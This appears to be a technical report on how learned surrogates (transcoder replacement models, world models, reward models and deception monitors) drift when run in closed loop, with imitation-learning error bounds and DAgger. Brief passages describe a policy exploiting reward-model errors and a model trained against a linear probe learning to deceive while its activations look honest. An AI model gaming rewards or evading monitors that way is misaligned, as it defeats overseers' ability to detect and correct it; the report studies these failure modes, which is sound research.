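# Open-loop training and closed-loop use of learned surrogates in AI alignment

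## What a surrogate is, and the two kinds of input it can be given

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often train a model to imitate something they can't easily use or study directly. A human judge may be too expensive to consult when a training run needs millions of judgements, and the inside of a large neural network may be too complex to follow. The model they use instead is called a surrogate, and the network, environment, judge or policy that supplied its training data is the target system. A surrogate usually learns from situations that the target produced. Once in use, it often helps produce the situations it has to handle next, and these may be unlike anything in its training data. Several fields have studied how far a surrogate then drifts from its target, mostly under different names.

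Four kinds of surrogate matter here. A replacement model is a copy of a neural network with some parts replaced by simpler, more readable ones, so that researchers can trace how the network arrives at an output. A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions, so that developers can train or test an agent without using the real environment. A reward model scores an AI system's outputs roughly as a human judge would, so that people don't have to rate every output during training. A monitor flags deceptive or harmful behaviour that nobody has time to look for by hand.

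The term "world model" is used most loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes world models as internal simulators of an environment and states that the field has no agreed definition. In this report, any learned simulator that takes actions as input counts as a world model.

Replacement models need more explaining. The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. These lists form the residual stream, which runs through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps:

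h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention module moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer then transforms each token's numbers separately, using one matrix, a simple nonlinear function and a second matrix. Both modules add their output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier modules.

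Single units in an MLP layer often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the layer hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wide network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few units active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built their replacement model from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each unit takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

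A monitor can be as simple as a linear probe, which takes a model's activations h, such as the residual stream at one layer, and computes their dot product φᵀh with a learned direction φ. A high value counts as a sign that some concept, such as deception, is present. Other monitors are language models that take a transcript of the watched model's actions as input.

### States from the target and states from the surrogate

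Write f for the target, g for the surrogate and s for a state, meaning whatever the surrogate receives as input: an activation vector, a run of video frames, a question with an answer. Let D(f) be the distribution of states that arise when the target runs by itself, and D(g) the distribution that arises when the surrogate is in use. Two average errors follow:

open-loop error = E[loss(g(s), f(s))], with s drawn from D(f)

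closed-loop error = E[loss(g(s), f(s))], with s drawn from D(g)

Open-loop training minimises the loss in the first line, but closed-loop deployment incurs the loss in the second. Both lines use the same surrogate, loss function and right answer to each input, and they differ only in where the states come from. In the second line, the surrogate g also determines the distribution of states, so changing g changes both the states it is evaluated on and its loss on those states.

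Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set up the same pair for a language model that learns software engineering from a stronger one. Both models are policies: rules that assign a probability to each possible action in each state. The state is the whole history of actions and tool outputs, so a wrong edit early on remains part of every later state. Ordinary fine-tuning draws its states from the teacher's distribution, and deployment draws them from the student's. (DAgger, the older remedy in the title, has the teacher label states that the student reached.)

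If the target supplies a single choice, such as the next word, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the surrogate gave to that choice. If the target supplies a full distribution p and the surrogate a distribution q, researchers use the KL divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero only when p and q agree. Cross-entropy averaged over the target's choices equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that does not depend on the surrogate, so training with either has much the same effect. The choice of states to average over still matters, because the KL divergence can be low on D(f) and high on D(g).

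Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not. The shift often has an outside cause, such as a product gaining new users, but in closed-loop deployment the surrogate itself causes it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of human drivers. Someone who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a network that receives the previous action as input can predict the current one very well on held-out recordings by repeating it. On the road, however, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the next input, and the car keeps braking.

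The closed-loop formula assumes that f gives an output for every state in D(g), but sometimes it doesn't. An MLP layer returns an output for any vector of the right length, and a human judge can rate any answer, though ratings cost money. A real environment, however, can't be set to every state a world model generates. If the model generates a frame in which a bowl has half dissolved, nobody can put a real table into that state to see what happens next. The usual workaround is to start the world model and the environment from the same state, apply the same actions to both, and compare the two trajectories.

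### Teacher forcing and its older relative

Models that generate sequences have had this problem for decades. Their standard training method is teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. The model predicts each word from the true words before it. If it gets the fourth word wrong, it still predicts the fifth from the correct first four. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls this a "comfort zone", because every step starts from the true text, however bad the last prediction was. In use, there is no true text, so the model continues from its own words.

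This mismatch is called exposure bias because training never exposed the model to its own errors. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), a common citation for the term, traces the bias to training on true words in places where the model will later receive its own predictions. Scheduled sampling, an early remedy, mixes some of the model's predictions into its training input. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analyse the bias as a problem of imitation. The language model imitates whoever wrote its training text, and each poor word takes it further from contexts that such a writer would have produced. These errors compound, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

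Engineers made the same distinction earlier in system identification, the fitting of equations to measurements of a machine or process. Ribeiro and Aguirre (2017), in *Parallel Training Considered Harmful?*, trace the terms "series-parallel" and "parallel" to an influential paper by Narendra and Parthasarathy. In the series-parallel configuration, a network predicts the next output from measured past outputs. In the parallel configuration, it starts from a few initial values and then uses its own past predictions in place of measurements.

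The choice of input can greatly change a surrogate's error. Suppose the true system follows y[k] = a·y[k−1] + u[k], where u is an outside input, and the surrogate has learned this rule exactly, except that it adds a small fixed error e at every step. Its one-step-ahead error is e for every value of a. In free run, its error δ follows δ[k] = a·δ[k−1] + e. With a = 0.5, this error never exceeds 2e. After 50 steps, it reaches 50e with a = 1 and passes 1,100e with a = 1.1. Whether closing the loop ruins a surrogate therefore also depends on whether the system damps or amplifies disturbances.

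Narendra and Parthasarathy preferred series-parallel training, partly because, they argued, a free-running model will differ little from the real system once errors become small. In the example, this holds when a = 0.5 but not when a = 1.1. Ribeiro and Aguirre compared the two training methods under one framework and found cases that favoured each. Parallel training generally did better in the more realistic cases, and both methods took about the same amount of computation. They studied small networks, typically with a few hundred weights, so the result is only suggestive for large models.

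MathWorks' software guide *Design Time Series NARX Feedback Neural Networks* uses "open loop" to mean series-parallel and "closed loop" to mean parallel. In its typical workflow, the user trains, validates and tests the network in open loop, and only then converts it to closed loop to predict several steps ahead. So the fit statistics the user sees describe the network's open-loop predictions, not the closed-loop predictions it will be used to make.

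### The reversed usage

Part of the literature on world models uses these words the other way round. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) feeds a model's predictions back to it as observations and calls the result an "open-loop rollout". This is consistent with control engineering, where an open-loop controller acts without measuring the effect. The same rollout can be called open-loop because no new observations arrive from the environment after the start, or closed-loop because the model's output returns to it as input.

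Other world-model papers follow the second reading. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes a "closed-loop gap" between training on true video history and running on generated history. *SkipWorld* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses "closed-loop" for prediction in which a navigation model's forecasts become its context. This report always uses the term in that sense, to mean that the surrogate's outputs are fed back into it, whether or not any real observation also enters. With an unfamiliar paper, it is safest to ignore the label and check what the model receives as input at the second step.

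### Where the loop runs

| Surrogate | Typical training data | Where the loop runs | What arrives as input in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | Activations of the original network | Through depth, from layer to layer | A residual stream that carries the errors of earlier replaced layers |
| World model | Recorded observations and actions | Through time | Its own earlier predictions |
| Reward model | Human judgements of existing outputs | Through policy optimisation | Outputs of a policy trained to score highly |
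| Monitor | Labelled examples of good and bad behaviour | Through changes to the watched model, or use of the verdicts in training | Behaviour or activations of a model that has since changed, perhaps in response to the verdicts |

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) offers a framework that covers all of these loops. It treats a generative model as a set of nested dynamical systems, in which one state evolves through the layers, another as the output grows, and a third as the model and the outside world exchange messages. It also counts weight updates as feedback, the slowest kind. The first two rows of the table belong to the fast processes and the last two mostly to weight updates. Loops can also operate inside one another. For example, a replacement model that writes a paragraph carries errors through its layers and then, word by word, through its text.

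The most confined case is depth, where surrogates for earlier layers affect the inputs to surrogates for later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder only on activations from the original network, and they note that when the replacement model runs, it gives the transcoder "off-distribution" activations that it produced itself. Each layer acts once on each token, so the feedback is strictly a chain rather than a loop. In their 18-layer model the chain has 17 links, because the first layer has no MLP. Researchers still have the original network, so they can switch between open-loop and closed-loop input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes clean-input evaluation, in which every replaced layer receives the original network's activations, from error-propagating evaluation, in which each receives whatever the earlier replacements produced. A third protocol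 replaces one layer at a time. If the surrogates reproduced each MLP's computation exactly, all three would give similar results. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes a related distinction between reconstruction, the error of each layer's imitation, and replacement, the agreement of the whole altered network with the original.

When a surrogate predicts through time, the chain of predictions has no fixed end. The robot world model that Bardhan and colleagues studied keeps a buffer of six recent encoded frames and generates five new ones at a time, which then enter the buffer. By the third round, the buffer contains no recorded frames. They argue that more teacher-forced training cannot fix the resulting decay, because such training by design never includes imperfect history.

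Reward models and monitors differ from both because they do not take their own output as input. Instead, a second learner sits between their outputs and their later inputs. It reacts to the scores, and may do so by finding the surrogate's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 candidate answers are equally good, and a reward model scores them correctly apart from random errors that average zero. A policy that learns to give the top-scoring answer has learned to give the one with the largest positive error, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean if the errors follow a bell curve. The average error over the 1,000 answers does not show this. World models have the same problem when something chooses among their predictions. The planner in *SkipWorld* screens 120 candidate routes and keeps those whose predicted endpoints look most like the goal, which favours routes where the model's predictions are too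 optimistic.

A monitor sometimes operates in an open loop. If a developer updates the watched model for reasons unrelated to the monitor and nobody acts on its verdicts, the monitor faces ordinary covariate shift. The loop closes once the verdicts affect the model, for example when they enter its training signal or when the developer ships the version that set off the fewest alarms.

The closest general theory of such reactions is performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they will later face. *Performative Prediction* (2020) separates the model in use from the model under evaluation. Its decoupled risk, E[loss(Z; θ′)] with Z drawn from D(θ), is the expected loss of parameters θ′ on data that results from deploying θ. As *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, deployment can change both the inputs and the outcomes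 that go with given inputs. The second kind of change goes beyond covariate shift and is more worrying for a monitor. A model trained against a linear probe might come to deceive while showing activations that used to accompany honesty. The right label for those activations would then have changed, making the probe's old training data wrong.

The natural response is to retrain on fresh data. Repeated retraining may settle on a performatively stable model, which is one that best fits the data its own deployment produces. A stable model is not necessarily optimal, because a different model might have lower error on the data that its own deployment would produce.

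## What the theorems say about compounding error

The most exact results on closed-loop error come from imitation learning. The target is an expert, a person or program that already performs some task, and the surrogate is a policy that copies the expert's actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy open-loop, by supervised learning on recordings of the expert. Researchers developed most of the theorems with robots and games in mind, and several of their assumptions fail for the surrogates used in alignment.

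### The quadratic bound

Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Write J(f) for the expected total cost when the expert f is in control, and J(g) for the cost when the imitator g is. The expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the probability that g would choose a different action in a random state from the expert's own runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the bound

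J(g) ≤ J(f) + εT²

If an imitator disagrees with the expert with average probability ε per step on the expert's states, its expected extra cost over T steps is at most εT². To prove this, let both policies start in the same state and face the same chance events. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the imitator's measured error rate applies until then. The probabilities of disagreement at the T steps average ε, so they sum to εT, and the chance that the two runs have diverged by any given step is at most εT. Nothing is known about the imitator's behavior after that, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT at each step, and summing over the T steps gives the bound.

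With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step and a run of T = 50 steps, an imitator makes 0.5 mistakes per run on average when it is on the expert's states. If each mistake added one unit of loss and had no later effect, the expected loss would be 0.5. Under the εT² bound, the expected loss could be as high as 25, half the maximum of 50.

Whether the imitator loses that much depends on when it makes mistakes. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain the quadratic growth with an imitator that errs with probability ε at every step and never recovers from its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the imitator then loses T−t+1 steps. For the numbers above, the expected loss is about 10.9. It reaches 25 only if the imitator has a 50% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at step 1 and no chance of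 one later, which still gives an average error rate of 0.01.

Errors can also undo each other. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

This happens in a chain of binary outputs if one slip flips every later output and the next slip flips them back. With the same ε and T, the chain makes about 9.4 mistakes. For small ε, the number of mistakes still grows with T², although half of the slips undo earlier ones.

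A run's total loss cannot exceed T, so the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 1/T. For example, it guarantees nothing about an imitator that is right 99.9% of the time on a task of 1,000 steps.

A learner may fail to recover from a mistake because its training data never showed it how, or because recovery is impossible. In an experiment by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell with the game Super Mario Bros., the expert program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller sometimes ended up right against one, a position missing from its training data, and often got stuck there. More recordings of the expert did not help because the expert never got stuck, though it would have known how to get free. By contrast, if a software agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs at step 3 of a 50-step task, the remaining steps will fail no matter who takes over.

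### DAgger and the expert who answers questions

That difference decides how much can be gained by training on the imitator's own states. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement on those states, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that

J(g) ≤ J(f) + uεT

The proof starts with a run that the imitator controls throughout. The expert then takes over the last step, then the last two, and so on until it controls the whole run. Each of these T changes replaces one action by the imitator with one by the expert. This changes the expected cost only where the two disagree, and by at most u. In the Mario example, u is a few steps' worth of delay. With u = 5, ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 2.5. In the deleted-file example, u is close to T, and the bound is back at 25.

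Getting a small ε on the imitator's own states is hard because every change to the imitator changes those states. An early solution, forward training, uses a separate policy for each step. The policy for step t learns from the expert's answers on the states reached by running the finished policies for steps 1 to t−1. This works, but a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

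DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains one policy for all steps:

1. Record some runs by the expert and fit a policy to them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not wander too far.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
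5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of learners that must commit to a choice before they find out how it will be scored. In round i the learner commits to a policy g(i). Its score is ℓ(i), the average loss on the states that g(i) itself produces, which is the closed-loop error defined earlier. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average score over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Write ε′ for the average loss of that best policy over the states from all rounds, and γ for the remaining gap, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the expert takes no actions in step 2, then

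lowest ℓ(i) ≤ average ℓ(i) ≤ ε′ + γ

So at least one policy in the sequence has a closed-loop error of about ε′ or less. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the earlier bound implies that this policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uε′T plus a constant. This assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs a number of rounds proportional to u²T².

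The proof of this guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The guarantee also holds for at least one policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last. And ε′ can be much larger than the error of ordinary cloning, because one policy must fit the expert's answers both on good states and on the odd states that early policies reached by mistake.

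Step 3 is the most demanding condition because it requires knowing what the expert would do in situations the expert would never have got into. A planning program can answer millions of such questions, but a human driver naming the right steering angle from a recording, without feeling the car respond, is much less reliable.

### How much data any method needs

Both bounds take an error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how low the loss can go with N recorded runs. They considered tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the right action in a state may differ from one step to the next. They proved that for every learning method there is a task on which the expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/N, capped at the maximum loss of T. A task twice as long can therefore require four times as many recordings for the same loss.

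A later paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), gives the intuition for the quadratic growth. At each step, the learner has a chance of about |S|/N of being in a state where it never saw the expert act. The chance that this has happened at least once by step t is about t|S|/N. In the worst task, the learner can't recover and incurs a loss of 1 at every step from then on. The expected loss at step t therefore grows in proportion to t, and its sum over T steps grows in proportion to T².

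The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert during N runs of its own, as DAgger does. So in the worst case DAgger is no better than cloning, which already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because u can be as large as T in such tasks. The result narrows the cases where DAgger helps to those in which recovery is possible and the learner lacks examples of it.

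Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that cloning solves the older worst-case example perfectly after a single recorded run. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε can do very badly, but a sensible learner would never learn that policy.

Knowing how the environment responds to every action helps the learner more than access to the expert, because the learner can then work out how to get back to familiar states. The 2021 paper shows that, with this knowledge, the loss grows as T^1.5 at worst, and that no method can improve on this exponent when there are three or more states. For T = 50, T^1.5 is about 354, compared with 2,500 for T².

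### When length does not matter

For more than a decade, many researchers took quadratic growth to be the price of behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the length of the task drops out altogether. Their learner minimises log loss, the cross-entropy objective that developers use to train language models. The conditions are as follows:

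- The set Π of policies that the learner can choose from includes the expert. This is called realisability.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number R.
- The size of Π, measured by log|Π|, does not grow with T. This is roughly true if the same parameters serve every step, as in a transformer that writes text.
- The expert is deterministic.

With probability 1−δ, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

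8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.085R. If a run earns a single reward of 1 for success, this bound is 0.085 whether the run has 50 steps or 5,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T, so the bound grows linearly with the number of steps and is about 4.2 for 50 steps. Earlier theory guaranteed linear growth only for methods that query the expert.

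The improvement comes from treating a whole run as one observation. The log losses of the single steps add up to the negative log probability that the policy assigns to the expert's full sequence of actions. Minimising the sum therefore fits the distribution of entire runs, and maximum likelihood theory bounds the error of that fit independently of T. The next step uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, which is the same whichever of them is in control because the runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore doesn't add the factor of T that it does in the older analysis.

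The εT² bound still holds when only ε is known about a policy. Foster and colleagues show that, under their conditions, training with log loss produces policies for which the bound is far too pessimistic.

Each condition matters. If every step has its own policy, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic rate returns for tasks that give a reward at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N, and these tasks can again require a number of runs proportional to T². Querying the expert does not remove that requirement. Linear growth in T is still possible if no single action changes the expert's expected reward by much.

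Realisability is the condition that real surrogates are most likely to break. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε₀, cloning that simply minimises the number of disagreements can lose an amount proportional to RTε₀, however many recordings it has. A guarantee without T holds only under a stricter measure of how far Π is from containing the expert, one that compares whole runs. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) concludes that a learner that can't represent the expert has to make some mistakes, and needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones lose the most.

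In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same architecture as the expert, so realisability held by design. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the normalised loss on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but they did on a task of closing brackets in the right order. This is probably because longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, which makes the learning problem itself harder.

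### Continuous actions

All these results measure error by counting disagreements, which makes sense for words or button presses but is poorly suited to steering angles, which an imitator almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. From n noise-free samples of a function with bounded slope, a learner can get within about 1/n of the true values, yet its expected rate of exact disagreement is 1. With ε = 1, the quadratic bound gives no useful guarantee.

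One might hope that small errors stay small if the system itself is well behaved. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore considered systems in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor per step, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner sees only recordings and does not know how the system responds to actions. Even so, they constructed a family of tasks on which some method achieves a small error η on the expert's states, while every method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy has an error in use of at least a constant times

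1.05^T · η

on some task in the family, until the error reaches a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. The factor is only about 11 after 50 steps, but about 17,000 after 200.

The construction uses two systems, each with coordinates x₁ and x₂. In the relevant region, the recordings contain movement only along x₂, where both systems and both experts look the same. Copying the expert there removes the influence of x₂ on x₁, which kept one of the systems stable without control. If a small error then displaces the state along x₁, the imitator responds in proportion to the displacement, with a strength a that the recordings do not determine. At each step, one system multiplies the displacement by 1 + μ + a and the other by −1 + μ/4 + a, where μ is a small positive constant. These factors differ by more than 2, so whatever a is, at least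 one of them has a magnitude above 1 and the error grows exponentially in that system.

In simulations of such a system, the loss on held-out recordings fell during training while performance in use got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped the random errors by itself.

If the uncontrolled system can be unstable, the factor becomes 2^T, and no kind of policy avoids it, provided the system has enough dimensions. For stable systems, the growth can be reduced or prevented. In the simulations, letting the policy commit to several actions at a time helped, as did using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can randomise differently in different states. Recordings that cover the neighbourhood of the expert's path well enough also rule out exponential growth for smooth policies. Knowing the system's dynamics rules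 it out too, because the learner can then consider only policies that keep the system stable.

### The rollout recursion

For a surrogate that predicts a continuous state and then continues from its own prediction, a simpler calculation is often more useful. Let s be the true state, ŝ the surrogate's version of it, and e(t) the distance between them after t steps. The next error is the distance between g(ŝ) and f(s). By the triangle inequality,

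|g(ŝ) − f(s)| ≤ |g(ŝ) − f(ŝ)| + |f(ŝ) − f(s)|

The first term on the right is the surrogate's one-step error at the state it is actually in. Call its upper limit ε. The second is at most L·e(t) if L is a Lipschitz constant of f, a limit on how much f can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the worst case, therefore,

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + ε

If the surrogate starts from the true state, the solution is e(t) = ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)). After 30 steps, it gives:

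| L | Error after 30 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 9.6ε | never exceeds 10ε |
| 1 | 30ε | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | about 164ε | grows exponentially |

This extends the earlier one-variable example to any system with a known L, but it gives an upper limit on the error rather than the exact error. The limit can be loose. With L = 1, errors that all point the same way add up to 30ε, while independent errors of typical size ε with no preferred direction add up to about √30·ε, or 5.5ε.

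The calculation also works with g(s) as the middle term instead of f(ŝ). Then ε is the one-step error on the true states, which open-loop testing measures, but L must be a Lipschitz constant of the surrogate. So a low test error gives a guarantee only if the surrogate does not amplify disturbances, which ordinary training does not ensure.

In 2018, Asadi, Misra and Littman proved a bound with the same geometric sum for learned models of environments that may be random. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the one-step error is at most ε everywhere, the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants can serve as L, as the two versions of the calculation suggest. Simchowitz and colleagues have a counterpart for policies. If the system under the learned policy damps disturbances by a factor ρ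 < 1 per step, the error in use is at most the training error times a constant proportional to 1/(1−ρ), however long the run. In their negative result, the learner can't check this condition without knowing the system.

### Which assumptions carry over

| Surrogate | Number of steps | Right answers on the surrogate's own inputs | Main obstacle to a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | Fixed by the number of layers | Cheap and exact | Sparse units can't fully represent an MLP |
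| World model | Open-ended | Only for states the real environment can reach | Continuous outputs, limited memory |
| Reward model | Rounds of policy training | Available, but people have to give them | The policy seeks out errors |
| Monitor | Rounds of changes to the watched model | Often unknown | The right answers may change |

Replacement models fit the theory best in some ways. The chain is short, which limits even exponential growth. In the 18-layer model described earlier, which has 17 links, the recursion gives 17ε for L = 1 and about 40ε for L = 1.1. The layers differ, however, so a single L is a crude summary. If layer ℓ adds an error ε(ℓ) and multiplies incoming errors by up to L(ℓ), each layer's error can be multiplied by up to the product of the factors of all later layers. A late layer that triples incoming errors would triple nearly all the earlier errors, and an average over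 layers would hide this.

A frozen MLP is also the ideal expert, because it returns the right output for any input and querying it only requires running one layer. Forward training is impractical for a long task, but it suits a network in which every layer needs its own surrogate anyway. Researchers would train the first surrogate, run it, train the second on the resulting activations, and so on. They would have to choose between two labels for each disturbed input. Using the original MLP's output on that input would train the surrogate to compute what the MLP computes. Using the MLP's output on the clean input would instead train the surrogate to repair earlier errors, which the original layer does not do, so the copy might match the network's outputs better but explain less well how the network works.

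The proof of the uεT bound can be carried out as an experiment. Researchers can replace the first layer, then the first two, and so on, leaving the rest of the network intact each time, and measure how much each additional replacement changes the output. These changes add up exactly to the change in the fully replaced network's output, so nobody has to assume a worst-case u. The favourable result by Foster and colleagues does not apply here, because the surrogates do not share parameters across layers, their outputs are continuous, and their sparsity means that they usually can't match the original exactly.

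World models share parameters across steps, and one that predicts discrete tokens with log loss comes closest to the conditions for length-independent error, especially if only a single final outcome matters. Realisability is doubtful, though, because the robot model with a buffer of six frames can't represent an effect that depends on something it saw twenty frames ago. For models that predict continuous frames, the recursion is the natural tool, and L depends on the scene. Small errors shrink when a block is sliding to a halt and grow when it is balanced on an edge.

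The exponential lower bound for continuous actions does not apply directly to a world model that runs on its own predictions. The bound relies on unknown dynamics, but here the dynamics are known, because each prediction becomes the next input. A developer who knows that the real environment damps disturbances could force the model to do the same. The problem of unknown dynamics returns when a policy trained inside the model starts to act on the real environment. Pure DAgger cannot be used to train world models, because a model can predict scenes that could not exist, and those scenes have no correct next state to train on.

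The argument behind the quadratic bound fails for reward models at its first step, which assumes that the surrogate stays on familiar inputs until an accident, which has probability ε. A policy trained to score highly leaves familiar inputs systematically rather than by accident. As in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate answers, it settles on the answer that the reward model overrates most, however small the average error.

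A weaker guarantee holds if the search is limited. Picking the best-scoring of n sampled answers can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, so the average error on the chosen answers is at most n times the original average. If errors range from 0 to 1 and average 0.01, the bound is 0.16 for n = 16. For n = 100 it is 1, which is no help because errors can't exceed 1 anyway. Reinforcement learning sets no such limit on how much more likely an answer can become.

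DAgger's guarantee carries over better than the quadratic bound does. The inequality with ε′ and γ uses no fact about sequences of actions, so it holds for any rule that turns a surrogate into a set of inputs, including "train a policy against this reward model and collect its answers". If people rate fresh answers in every round, the loss is suitable, and some single reward model fits the ratings from all rounds, then the reward model from at least one round will be accurate on the answers of the policy trained against it. However, the guarantee may require far more rounds of ratings than anyone would pay for.

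Even this guarantee may not hold for monitors. When a watched model behaves in a new way, there may be no one who knows whether it was being deceptive, so the expert's answer is missing for the inputs where the method needs it. And if training against the monitor changes what a given pattern of activations means, data from different rounds will attach opposite labels to the same input. DAgger pools old and new data to stay stable, but no single monitor can fit these conflicting labels, so ε′ stays high however many rounds follow.

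## Replacement models tested on clean inputs and on their own

Of the four kinds of surrogate, replacement models are the easiest to test both on clean inputs and on their own, because the original network can still supply the clean inputs and the correct answers. Researchers can also add every error back and see what the corrected copy still gets wrong.

### How transcoders learn

The simplest kind is the per-layer transcoder. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained one for each MLP layer of a language model that reads a list of a cell's active genes and names the type of cell. For an MLP input x, each transcoder computes

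z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, the transcoder's counterpart to a neuron. A row of W_enc determines which inputs activate the feature, and a column of W_dec is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the imitation. The second pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse imitation.

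In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, features also write to later layers. Let x(ℓ) be the input of MLP layer ℓ in the original network and y(ℓ) its true output. Then

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a learned threshold. The loss adds up the errors and penalties of all layers:

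Σ over ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ over ℓ and i of tanh(c·‖W_i(ℓ)‖·a_i(ℓ))

Here W_i(ℓ) concatenates the output vectors of feature i in layer ℓ, one for each layer it writes to, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty approximates a count of the active features. It also grows with the length of the output vectors, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match doesn't lower it.

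Both losses compare each surrogate's output with the true output of the same layer, on inputs from the original network. As in teacher forcing, the surrogate for layer 3 never receives the errors of the surrogate for layer 2.

The surrogates run in closed loop when researchers replace all the MLPs at once. After the first replaced layer, the stream contains ŷ(1) in place of y(1). The second encoder selects its features from this disturbed stream and adds an error of its own. The attention modules also run on the disturbed stream, so an error on one token can spread to others and change the attention weights between tokens. The layer-wise loss doesn't measure these effects, and it penalizes an error of a given size equally in the first layer and the last.

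### Replacing many MLPs at once

Ameisen and colleagues tested the full replacement of their 18-layer model on short passages from a public text collection, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely token as the original for about 50% of these tokens. Agreement increased with the number of features and was higher than with per-layer transcoders.

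This test is harder than one on ordinary text because the original model has low confidence in its predictions of the selected tokens, so a small shift in probabilities can change which token ranks first. But a match requires only that the top token agree, and the rest of the distribution may still differ a good deal. The 50% figure also combines the errors each layer would make on clean inputs with the further errors caused by disturbed inputs. Ameisen and colleagues say that errors can compound across layers, but the figure alone does not measure by how much.

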